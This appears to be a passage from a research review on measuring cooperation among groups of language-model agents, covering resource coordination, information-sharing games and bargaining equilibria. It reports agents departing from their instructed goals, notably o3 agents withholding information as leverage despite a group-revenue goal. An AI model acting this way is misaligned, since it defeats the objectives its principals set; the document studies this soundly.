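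In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested much newer models on a problem where agents had to spread out. Each agent has one computing job to finish before a deadline. In the final round, nine agents remain, and each can request server A, request server B or wait. Server A can complete six jobs and server B can complete two. Server A has just recovered from a failure. The official status report still lists it as unavailable, but every agent sees a record of a successful request there. The agents cannot communicate.

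If *a* agents request A and *b* request B, the number of completed jobs is

min(*a*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

A group can complete at most eight jobs, which it does by sending seven requests to A and two to B. If it sends all nine to A, it completes only six. Across 24 groups per model, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each averaged 6.00 jobs and GPT-6 Luna averaged 6.04, because nearly every agent chose A. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 4.88 because too many of its agents chose B.

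This is not a common-interest task, because the experimenters told each agent to complete its own job, gave no group goal, and made the agents compete for places. Selfishness is still a poor explanation for the loss, because if the other eight agents all request A, the ninth would help both itself and the group by choosing B. It is certain to succeed at B but has a 6/9 chance at A.

Selfishness should make little difference here. Nine agents with identical prompts and no way to talk can't assign themselves different servers, so the group does best when each chooses A with about 74% probability, which completes 7.40 jobs on average. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that selfish agents who knew the capacities and the number of rivals would settle on 81%, which completes 7.29. Selfishness would therefore reduce the total by about 0.11 jobs, but most of the models fell about 1.4 short of 7.40.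 The agents did not know how many rivals remained, but this doesn't seem to explain the crowding among Haiku's agents, who all still chose A when the experimenters told them there were nine.

The experimenters then showed each agent a random number between 0 and 1 without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each agent saw a different one. Across the experiment, both arrangements used the same set of prompts. The table shows the average number of completed jobs.

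| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents chose A about equally often in both arrangements, in 160 of 216 decisions with shared numbers and 158 with different ones. They mostly chose B when their numbers were high, so most of a group chose B together when its members shared a high number, while groups with different numbers split between A and B. Haiku ignored the numbers and did not devise a rule for splitting up. When the experimenters added a rule that agents with numbers below 0.22 should request B and all others A, Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average.

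Ezaki and colleagues did not test a group goal in this task, so it is unclear whether one would have prompted Haiku to look for such a rule. In an earlier experiment, they gave agents a collective loss to avoid and a target for how many should take part. Reasoning agents that saw the same identifier still all made the same choice. When agents received private random numbers instead, losses came close to what independent choices would produce. This suggests that an instruction to maximize completed jobs would not have been enough without something to tell the agents apart.

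### A planning failure and a selfish agreement

*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts four experiments on human teamwork for language models. The groups that did badly failed for quite different reasons. In the Map Task, a guide describes a route and a follower draws it on a map. GPT-5.5 drew 52% of the route correctly when the guide could not see the drawing and 98% when it could. Some of that gap may have been unavoidable, because the experimenters did not let the guide use grid coordinates.

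In Shape Factory, agents fill orders for shapes. Each can make one speciality for $15 and any other shape for $40, but its orders never include its speciality. If one agent sells its speciality to another for $25, the seller gains $10 and the buyer saves $15. In one run with ten agents, an agent described the team as "active but fragmented" as the deadline approached, while another stopped trading and made five kinds of shape itself. Chen and colleagues classify this as a failure to coordinate around a shared goal, although they had told each agent to maximize its own money. Selfish agents should also want these trades, so poor planning is still the likelier explanation. Haggling over the price could have contributed, and instructing the agents to cooperate would remove any reason to haggle.

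The third game, DayTrader, is a social dilemma. Agents invest either privately, which doubles their money, or in a common pool, which triples it and divides the proceeds equally. With three agents, a dollar in the pool returns $3 to the group but only $1 to the investor, compared with $2 from a private investment. The top earner in a round also gets a bonus. Chen and colleagues told the agents to maximize their personal balance, and those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used the pool. In one failed run, the agents discussed the choice, understood one another, and agreed to invest privately because private returns were "too reliable to risk on the group pot".

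A second set of agents kept the same financial goal but received advice from research on human teamwork, such as checking that partners have understood a message. Claude's agents now made 83% of their investments in the pool, and their average wealth rose from $3,436 to $5,143. They could evidently coordinate on the better option, so inability did not cause their original result. GPT-5.5's agents barely responded, making 3.7% of their investments in the pool, up from 3.5%. Only an instruction to maximize the group's total would show whether they could coordinate too. However, each condition may have involved very few runs. In the study's hidden-profile task, every reported accuracy is a multiple of one third, as a single group of three agents would produce.

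## When agents told to help still withhold

Unless agents pursue the goal in the instruction, an instructed run doesn't measure what they can do together. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut tested whether agents pursue that goal, using a game in which they lose nothing by helping. Several models did badly, and the researchers concluded that some of them understood the task but withheld information.

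Ten copies of one model play colleagues at a company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, each needing four pieces chosen at random. A completed task earns $10,000, and a new one replaces it. On its turn, an agent can request, send and submit as much as it likes. The sender of a piece keeps a copy, and a public directory lists who holds what. Agents can also send false values, which halve the recipient's revenue from the task but cost the sender nothing.

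The prompt gives every agent the goal of "maximizing the system's overall revenue" and tells it to cooperate, so all the ordinary runs are instructed runs. An agent earns nothing by ignoring a request, but ignoring it can prevent the group from completing a task.

### What perfect cooperation would produce

Suppose that every agent requests all the pieces it lacks and answers every request it receives. It sends its requests in one round and submits both tasks in the next. Only then does it see its two new tasks, so it has to start again in the following round. Each agent completes two tasks every two rounds, which gives

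10 agents × 2 tasks × (20 / 2) = 200 tasks.

Yadav and colleagues ran a script that follows this policy, and it averaged 204 tasks. The extra tasks arise because pieces spread through the group, so agents have less to ask for as the game goes on.

The eight models, all from 2025, completed between 5.8% and 78.9% as many tasks as the script. OpenAI's o3 completed 16.9% as many, while the smaller o3-mini completed 50.4%. Tasks completed had almost no correlation (0.16) with general capability, as measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78. The support for the study's title therefore comes mostly from the comparison between o3 and o3-mini.

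The script's 204 may also be too high a reference for these runs. Agents move in a random order each round, so an agent that has already moved when a request arrives can't answer until the next round, perhaps after the requester's next turn. Suppose that four different agents hold the missing pieces. The number of them who move before the requester in the first round is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. If *j* of them do, all *j* must move before the requester again in the next round, which has a probability of 1/(*j* + 1). The chance that all four pieces arrive in time is therefore

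(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or about 46%.

Otherwise the task takes three rounds. The average is then 2.54 rounds per task, so ten perfectly willing agents would complete about 157 tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best model, completed 161.

Yadav and colleagues say that the script follows the same timing as the models, but also that it automates both requests and replies, which could remove this delay. In the runs where agents handled both themselves, no model averaged more than 166.4 tasks, even with extra help. Gemini may therefore have been close to the best achievable outcome. The delay can't explain why o3 completed only 34 tasks.

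### Automating half of the exchange

Yadav and colleagues automated either the replies or the requests to find out where the other models went wrong. When replies were automated, agents only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks, which the experimenters treat as a test of competence. When requests were automated, the system asked for every missing piece in every round and agents had to decide whether to answer, which they treat as a test of cooperation. The last three columns show tasks completed as a percentage of the script's total.

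| Model | Tasks, ordinary runs | Ordinary runs | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
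| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash is the clearest case of limited skill. Its agents completed 86.4% of the script's total when the system made the requests and they only had to answer, but they did poorly when they had to make the requests themselves, even though answers were guaranteed.

The results for o3 are the reverse. Automating the requests made no difference, while automating the replies raised its total from 34 tasks to 194. Measured against the script, o3's competence shortfall would be 170 tasks, but automating the replies removes most of that shortfall without changing o3's abilities. Answering a request means copying a listed name and number into a message, which is hardly harder than asking for it. A group can therefore fail under a cooperative instruction even though its members have most of the skills they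 need.

### Bargaining over free information

The prompt also asked agents to write down private thoughts each round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these thoughts for what they call hard defection, meaning phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting one's own task first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". GPT-5-mini agents proposed direct swaps.

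The agents seem to have kept another motive despite the instruction. An agent that wants the group to earn as much as possible has no reason to bargain, because the quickest way to complete tasks is to send everything at once. Bargaining would make more sense for an agent that wanted to get its own tasks done and thought it needed something to offer in return.

Another quotation from o3 suggests a different explanation, that the agent thought it would lose any information it sent. It planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", but senders always keep their copy. The printed prompt doesn't include this fact, and its instruction to use the send command to "transfer" information could easily be read as giving the information away. An agent could learn that it kept its copy by noticing that pieces it had sent were still on its list. An agent that didn't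 notice might have held back pieces it needed for its own tasks, even if it cared only about the group's revenue.

Other parts of the prompt may have encouraged rivalry. A revenue board listed each agent's earnings and marked the receiving agent's own line with "(YOU)". The printed example shows ten individual amounts but no total, although the agents were supposed to maximize the total. The prompt also included a warning that agents could alter information. Yadav and colleagues stress that agents began to talk like traders even though the game has no market. But a setting with a company, dollar revenues and possible cheating may have been enough to suggest one.

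The thoughts are imperfect evidence. In the prompt's examples, they come after the list of actions, so they may explain a choice the agent has already made. A keyword search also counts "I will leverage the directory" the same as "I will keep this as leverage", and it misses an agent that ignores a request without comment. Agents saw their own earlier thoughts and one another's messages, so one remark about bargaining could lead to many more in the same run. Still, stray uses of a word can't explain a gap as large as the one between 39.3% and zero. The gap is good evidence that o3 approached the game as a negotiation, but not that it understood it would lose nothing by sharing.

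### Why o3-mini is a harder case

Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini and GPT-5-mini as unwilling to cooperate, because both did badly when the system made the requests. They write in the lay summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that many of the models "refused" to help. That is a poor description of o3-mini, which answered 94.6% of requests in its ordinary runs and showed hard defection in only 0.1% of its thoughts.

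The next table compares the three models that did worst on this test. The last two columns show how many tasks agents submitted out of those they could have submitted.

| Model | Requests answered, ordinary | Requests answered, requests automated | Ready tasks submitted, ordinary | Ready tasks submitted, requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94.6% | 76.5% | 95.4% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 65.0% | 95.1% | 70.5% |
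| o3 | 60.1% | 61.7% | 44.6% | 42.6% |

Submitting a finished task earns money for both the agent and the group, so neither selfishness nor generosity explains a failure to submit. Yet o3-mini's agents left about 40% of their finished tasks unsubmitted when the system made the requests. Agents evidently still had to submit tasks in this condition, so it doesn't measure only willingness to share. GPT-5-mini's results also complicate the experimenters' interpretation, because it answered a larger share of requests than before but its total fell from 79 tasks to 38.

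Too many incoming requests could explain both results. At the start of the game, ten agents with two tasks each lack about 72 pieces in total. The system requests all of them at once, about seven per agent, and repeats the unanswered requests every round. In ordinary runs, an o3-mini agent sent only about two messages per turn, counting both requests and replies. An agent writing seven replies with exact names, values and recipients might easily fail to submit its own work.

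Other results count against this explanation. Gemini-2.5-Flash received the same kind of requests and did far better than before, so the load was manageable for at least one small model. And o3-mini didn't slow down as its message history grew. It completed 55, 103 and 155 tasks in games of 10, 20 and 30 rounds, which is a steady five or so per round. Doubling the number of agents to 20 also made little difference, since its total went from 51% to 47% of the estimated maximum of 200 or 400. (Yadav and colleagues report a collapse in the submission rate with 20 agents, but they appear to have calculated that figure as completed tasks divided by 400, which isn't comparable with the rate for ten agents.)

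A longer history can reduce cooperation in some models. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested this in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it was shown one past round and 25% when it was shown 80, while six other models cooperated at least 93% of the time at every history length. Confusion or a change in the model's goal could cause such a decline, so the result doesn't show which of these happened to o3-mini.

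The response rate doesn't settle it either, because the loss from missing replies depends on whether the same requests went unanswered repeatedly. If each automated request has an independent 76.5% chance of an answer in every round, a task that needs four pieces would take about 2.9 rounds, and a group that submitted everything would complete around 137 tasks. But agents cannot swap a blocked task for another. If an agent that ignores a request keeps ignoring it, nearly every agent would soon be stuck with two blocked tasks, and the group would complete only about ten. The actual total was about 35, so missing replies could account for anything from a modest part of the loss to all of it.

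The underlying figures are also uncertain, because each condition had only five runs per model. Another table in the study lists the same o3-mini result with a response rate of 70.5% instead of 94.6%. GPT-5-mini's ordinary total appears once as 78.7 ± 8.6 and once as 75.2 ± 33.7. The coded o3-mini thoughts come from runs that averaged 27 tasks, not the 103 in the main results. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini's groups did very badly while hardly ever mentioning leverage or withholding, which makes deliberate refusal even less likely.

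### A protocol, a bonus and hidden revenues

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes. First, they gave agents a protocol of requesting everything they needed, sending what others requested and submitting at once. Second, they paid the sender a bonus of $1,000 (10% of a task's value) for each piece it shared. Third, they hid the revenue board, the system's public messages and the agents' earlier thoughts. The table shows the average number of tasks.

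| Model | Ordinary | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
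| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

The experimenters conclude that protocols help models that lack competence and that small payments help models that lack the will to cooperate. o3's nearly threefold increase under the bonus fits this conclusion, but GPT-5-mini's results don't, because it passed the competence test with 95.3% yet gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol paid nothing for sharing, so GPT-5-mini can't have had a strong tendency to withhold. It may not have interpreted "cooperate" as an instruction to answer requests straight away.

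Both changes helped o3 mainly by getting it to submit more of its finished tasks, rather than by getting it to share more. Under the protocol, it submitted 73.3% of its finished tasks, up from 44.6%, but answered slightly fewer requests (56.5%, down from 60.1%). With the bonus, it submitted 77.4% of its finished tasks and answered 68.6% of requests, though the bonus paid nothing extra for submissions.

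An agent that shares more when offered a bonus isn't necessarily selfish. If the bonus counts towards the system's revenue, an agent that cares only about the group also has a reason to share more. A confused agent may also share more because it can infer from the payment that the experimenter wants it to share.

Hiding information helped o3-mini more than either of the other changes. This may mean that the revenue board had made its agents competitive, or that a shorter prompt was easier to handle. We can't tell which, because the experimenters removed three things at once. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) offers some support for the first possibility. It varied which of ten agents could observe one another's past actions, and in a public goods game the group did best when agents had no information about others. But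 those agents pursued individual objectives. The agents here were told to serve the group, so the board should have had a similar effect only if they still cared about their own entry on it.

The study lacks a run without the cooperative instruction. If o3 would also have completed about 34 tasks when told nothing about the group, or when told to maximize its own revenue, the instruction probably had no effect. If it would have completed far fewer, the instruction worked to some extent, but only raised the total to 34. Without W_D, the size of the motive shortfall is unknown for all eight models.

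Changes to the same environment could also separate unwillingness from overload. The experimenters could automate requests and submissions, so that agents only have to reply. If o3-mini still left requests unanswered, forgetting to submit could not be the reason. They could deliver all the requests in one short list, which would reduce the work without changing anyone's incentives. They could also state plainly that senders keep a copy of what they send, and remove the revenue board while leaving everything else in place.

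### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of this game with newer models, but related experiments suggest that its results don't carry over to them straightforwardly. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 32 problems between two copies of a model, each of which saw only part of the facts, and compared the pair's score with that of a single copy that saw everything. Across 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, more capable models lost less by working in pairs, while the weakest lost roughly half of their solo score.

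Pairs tended to fail because they made up facts, did not ask for what they lacked, did not combine the two halves, or accepted an answer without checking it. A prompt that addressed all four problems recovered a substantial part of the loss, which suggests that the loss came more from poor conversation than from reluctance. Unlike in the company game, the pair produced a single shared answer, so neither agent had its own task or revenue to protect.

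Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested whether 13 models, many of them recent, would share information freely without being told to cooperate. Five copies of a model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions after testing each function at only a few points. Each agent's objective was its own average score. The prompt mentioned a shared message board but not who else might use it. In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions and eight tests per function, so pooling their results could have given each agent up to five times as much data.

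Stronger models generally posted more messages. GPT-6 Astra's groups posted about 35 per run, Gemini 4 Argon's 29 and GPT-6.1 Sol's 28, while GPT-6 Luna's posted none. Argon's average score rose from 0.629 out of 1 without the board to 0.943 with it. One Argon agent asked the others to "HOLD your queries" while it found out which inputs mattered, and they then divided up the remaining tests. Astra and Sol gained only about 0.1 each, partly because their agents often shared results only after using up most of their tests.

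Capability alone does not explain the results, since Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing. But their silence is a much weaker sign of unwillingness than silence in the company game, because nobody had asked these agents for anything or told them that they had colleagues. This was in effect a default run for free sharing, and the experimenters could add an instructed run by telling all five agents to maximize the group's average score. If Opus then began to post, that would suggest it had been silent because of its goals or because it didn't know about the others.

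In another version, Eichhorn and colleagues replaced the board with a shared-folder file in which a fictitious agent asked for data. Of 150 Luna agents, 149 saw the request and none answered. Some Claude Fable 5.1 agents reasoned that the request was irrelevant to their assignment or might be untrustworthy, a sensible way to treat an unexplained file. One GPT-5.6 Terra agent planned to share its observations but finished without doing so. An observer who saw only the missing reply could not have distinguished that agent from one that had decided to withhold.

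Agents can also miss information because they look too early. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave agents that didn't know about each other a shared file store, where each needed a result that the other would write. When an ordinary workflow instruction told GPT-6 Astra agents to check the store again, nearly all did so after their partner had written its result. Without that instruction, none did. A count of unused information would look much the same if the partner had refused to share.

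Knowing what is worth sharing is partly a skill, and models can learn it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, trained three small models on a game in which each agent sees part of a table of ratings and the team must pick the best option. An agent earned more reward for a true statement the more it raised the probability that its teammates should assign to the right answer. Repeating what everyone knew earned nothing. The trained models disclosed more of their private evidence and scored higher on seven kinds of task that they had not trained on. But this training both teaches models what to share and rewards them for sharing it, so the improvement can't show whether they had lacked the skill or the incentive.

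### Helping against instructions

A motive can also survive an instruction to be selfish. Malenfant tested this in a simplified version of the warning game, where an agent can earn a sure 0.35 points by working on its own case or pay a fee to uncover a danger that threatens its partner. The scripted partner always does its part, so paying the fee guarantees the team reward and working alone forfeits it. If the agent receives a share *α* of the one-point team reward and the fee is *k*, paying is better for the agent only when

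*α* > 0.35 + *k*.

With a fee of 0.10, for example, its share must exceed 45%. The team as a whole gains from the warning at any share.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely across nine fees, but Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Although their assigned objective was their own payoff, they paid to protect the partner in 97.9% and 46.3%, respectively, of the decisions where doing so left them worse off. When Malenfant separately tested whether they knew which action paid them more, both answered correctly every time. In their written explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner safe.

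This is clearer evidence of a leftover motive than o3's talk of leverage, because the comprehension check makes it unlikely that the agents misunderstood the payoffs. It also affects the other half of the comparison: if agents told to be selfish keep helping, W_D is higher than it would be for truly selfish agents, and the motive shortfall is underestimated.

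## Why self-interested agents may not reach what cooperators reach

A high instructed ceiling doesn't show that self-interested agents could have done as well, even if every agent pursues exactly the goal it receives. The clearest case is a prisoner's dilemma that two agents play only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

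Agents that want to maximize joint welfare cooperate and score 4 points together. A self-interested agent scores one point more by defecting, whatever its partner does, so two such agents both defect and score 2 points together. The motive shortfall is 2 points, but neither agent has made a mistake, and a more capable agent with the same goal would also defect.

The shortfall also does not show that the agents were hostile. An agent that is indifferent to its partner defects, and so does a hostile one. An experimenter could tell them apart by letting each agent harm its partner in a way that also lowers its own payoff, which an indifferent agent would decline to do.

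### The best outcome selfish agents can sustain

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, because either player could gain a point by defecting.

Two ratios measure how much joint welfare is lost in equilibrium. The price of anarchy is W* divided by the joint welfare of the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability is W* divided by that of the best one. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 4/2 = 2.

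The price of stability and the price of anarchy differ in a stag hunt. Suppose two players get 4 points each if both hunt the stag, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and anyone who hunts hares gets 2. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, with a total of 8 points, and so is both hunting hares, with a total of 4. The price of stability is 1 because the best equilibrium reaches the highest possible total, and the price of anarchy is 2 because the worst reaches only half of it. Selfish agents can sustain the best outcome here, but they can also get stuck in the worse one.

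Let W_E be the joint welfare of the best equilibrium, which is the most that self-interested agents can sustain. It splits the motive shortfall in two:

W_C − W_D = (W_C − W_E) + (W_E − W_D)

W_C − W_E is how much even skilled selfish agents lose because of their incentives. W_E − W_D is how much they could recover without caring more about one another, by playing better or settling on a better equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the whole shortfall of 2 points is W_C − W_E, so the agents need different goals or different rules to close it. If selfish agents hunt hares in the stag hunt, their whole shortfall of 4 points is W_E − W_D, and better reasoning or communication might help them.

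Repeating the game is one such change. Suppose each round of the prisoner's dilemma has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Each player cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. A player that keeps cooperating expects 5 × 2 = 10 points, while one that defects from the first round expects 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. Cooperation is now an equilibrium, and W_E rises to the level of full cooperation.

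Cooperation depends on the uncertain ending. If both players know which round is last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. W_E therefore depends on the exact rules, and changing the number of rounds, or what agents know about it, may change W_E without changing W*.

### Two traders with private values

Private information can also keep selfish agents from reaching W*, even when they both want to trade. Suppose a seller owns an object worth *s* to the seller and *b* to a buyer. Each knows only its own value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they trade, joint welfare rises by *b* − *s*, whatever the price.

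Honest cooperators tell each other their values and trade whenever *b* is greater than *s*. This happens half the time, and the average gain is then 1/3, so their expected surplus is 1/6.

Selfish traders have a reason to lie. Suppose they agree to report their values and trade at the average of the two reports if the buyer's is higher. A buyer with a value of 0.8 who reports *r* to an honest seller expects to gain

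0.8*r* − 0.75*r*².

A buyer who reports honestly gains 0.16, but one who reports 0.53 gains about 0.21. The lower report loses some trades but lowers the price of the rest. The seller has the same reason to exaggerate, and when both misreport, they miss trades that would have benefited them both.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure leads two selfish traders to make every beneficial trade unless an outsider subsidizes them or one of them must take part at an expected loss. The proof assumes that the traders' values are independent, that the ranges of those values overlap, and that every value in each range is possible. The result covers free conversation as well as formal rules, because a coordinator could reproduce any equilibrium of any negotiation by asking both traders for their values, working out what they would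 have done, and carrying out the result. A limit proved for honest reports to a coordinator therefore applies to every negotiation.

An outsider could remove the incentive to misreport by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither trader's report would then affect the price that trader pays or receives. But each trader would gain the whole surplus from the trade, *b* − *s*, so the outsider would have to add the same amount again, or 1/6 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy is enough in this case.

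Without a subsidy, selfish traders can at best trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. They achieve this in one equilibrium of a game where both name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In that equilibrium, a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value *s* asks 2*s*/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.8 then offers about 0.62 and a seller with a value of 0.6 asks 0.65, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 0.2.

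Since a positive gap of *x* between the values has probability density 1 − *x*, the expected surplus is

∫ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x*, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64.

The 9/64 that selfish traders can realize is about 84% of 1/6. They miss 44% of the beneficial trades, but these are the least valuable ones. If a pair of language models realized 9/64 in the default run and 1/6 in the instructed run, the whole motive shortfall would be W_C − W_E, and the models would have bargained as well as selfish traders can.

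The proportion depends on which values are possible. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that when the values are independent, the best procedure for selfish traders always preserves at least half of the surplus, and that some cases come arbitrarily close to half. If only a few values are possible, selfish traders may lose nothing. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each equally likely, and a fixed price of 2 produces every beneficial trade. Experimenters who draw values from a short list should therefore calculate W_E for that list instead of using the 84%.

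Social dilemmas have no such floor. If mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma gave each player 100 points, mutual defection gave each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gave 101, selfish agents would still defect and score a total of 2 points out of a possible 200.

### When the ordering fails

We normally expect W_C to be at least W_E, and W_E to be at least W_D. Neither inequality is guaranteed, and if one fails, the corresponding difference is negative.

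W_C can fall below W_E because experimenters calculate W_E for perfectly skilled agents but measure W_C on real ones. Untrained GPT-3.5 pairs averaged 0.7 points out of 15 under a shared goal, and skilled selfish negotiators would surely have done better. In such cases, W_C − W_E mostly reflects the instructed agents' errors, so it is a poor measure of the effect of incentives.

W_D can exceed W_E when agents are less selfish than their instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points, but GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of four one-shot dilemmas. Two players who each cooperate half the time in the prisoner's dilemma score 3 points on average, one more than W_E. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* that people in the trading game also did better than any equilibrium allows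 when they could talk beforehand, especially face to face. They often coordinated on a single price that reflected both values.

In equilibrium, every agent's expectations are correct, so even entirely selfish agents can beat W_E if they are wrong about each other. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) studies two kinds of mistaken trader in the simultaneous-price game. The simpler kind expects the other trader's price to fall anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, as it would if that trader were honest. The more sophisticated kind expects to face one of these simpler traders.

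Two simple traders both bid too aggressively and trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. Their expected surplus is 1/12, well below the equilibrium 9/64. (Crawford gives 1/24, which appears to be one trader's gain instead of both traders' combined.) Two sophisticated traders overestimate how aggressive the other will be and compensate with more generous offers. Their expected surplus is just over 0.15, above the equilibrium level, so a W_D above W_E doesn't prove goodwill.

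### Language models against an equilibrium

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* allows a direct comparison of W_D with an equilibrium. A seller and a buyer negotiate how much of a product the buyer will order and what it will pay. The seller's production cost is common knowledge, but only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Both agents know how much each round of delay reduces their payoffs. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because only one side has private information.

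In the calculated equilibrium, agents agree after 1.25 rounds on average. The table compares this equilibrium with 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The figures are percentages of the surplus that would be available if both sides knew the demand and agreed immediately.

| | Surplus before delay costs | Surplus after delay costs | Average rounds |
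|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 96.4% | 1.25 |
| All nine models | 95.4% | 66.2% | 2.98 |
| Three flagship models | 98.9% | 65.3% | 3.25 |

Selfish agents could have realized the full surplus before delay costs, so incentives can't explain why the models lost about 4.6 percentage points. Of that loss, 2.9 points came from poor terms in otherwise profitable deals, 1.1 from failed negotiations, and 0.6 from deals that left one side with a loss. Almost all the loss-making deals involved the weakest models.

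Delay reduced the results far more. The flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) found nearly the best terms but took so long that their final result was slightly below the average. The gap of about 30 points between the equilibrium and the models' results, once delay is counted, is part of W_E − W_D, so better selfish play could have closed it. How much this gap matters in practice depends on how harmful delay really is, because language models can exchange several offers in seconds.

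### Skills the instruction makes unnecessary

An instructed run also tests fewer skills than a default run. When all agents share a goal and know it, they no longer need to do several things on which selfish agents depend:

- They don't need to make their promises credible. A selfish agent that promises to repay a favour later must give its partner a reason to believe it will, such as a deposit or a reputation to protect.
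- They don't need to check one another's claims for lies, though they may still have to check for mistakes. A selfish buyer might understate what an object is worth to it.
- They don't need to resist exploitation. An agent that gives away everything useful to the group does well among cooperators but may earn nothing among selfish agents.
- They don't need to divide the gains in a way that everyone accepts, because the division doesn't change the total.

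In *CoopEval*'s trust game, the first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides whether to share the returns. If the first player invests, both get 10 points when the second shares, but the first gets 0 and the second gets 20 when it doesn't. Joint welfare is 20 either way, so agents told to maximize it can get the top score without showing that they would share.

A selfish second player earns more by keeping the returns than by sharing them, so the first doesn't invest, and they end up with 4 points each. To reach 20, they would need a way to make the second player's promise to share believable. A perfect W_C doesn't show whether the agents could devise one.

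Resisting exploitation can also make agreement more likely. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models in which both sides had private values. The buyer profile that conceded fastest got the smallest share of the surplus and reached agreement least often. Conceding gradually lets a buyer find out how low a price the seller will accept, a chance it loses if it makes large concessions early. The models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that fast concessions alone caused the failures. But the habit of accommodating a partner, which does no harm in an instructed run, may be a handicap in a default one.

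### Changing what selfish agents can reach

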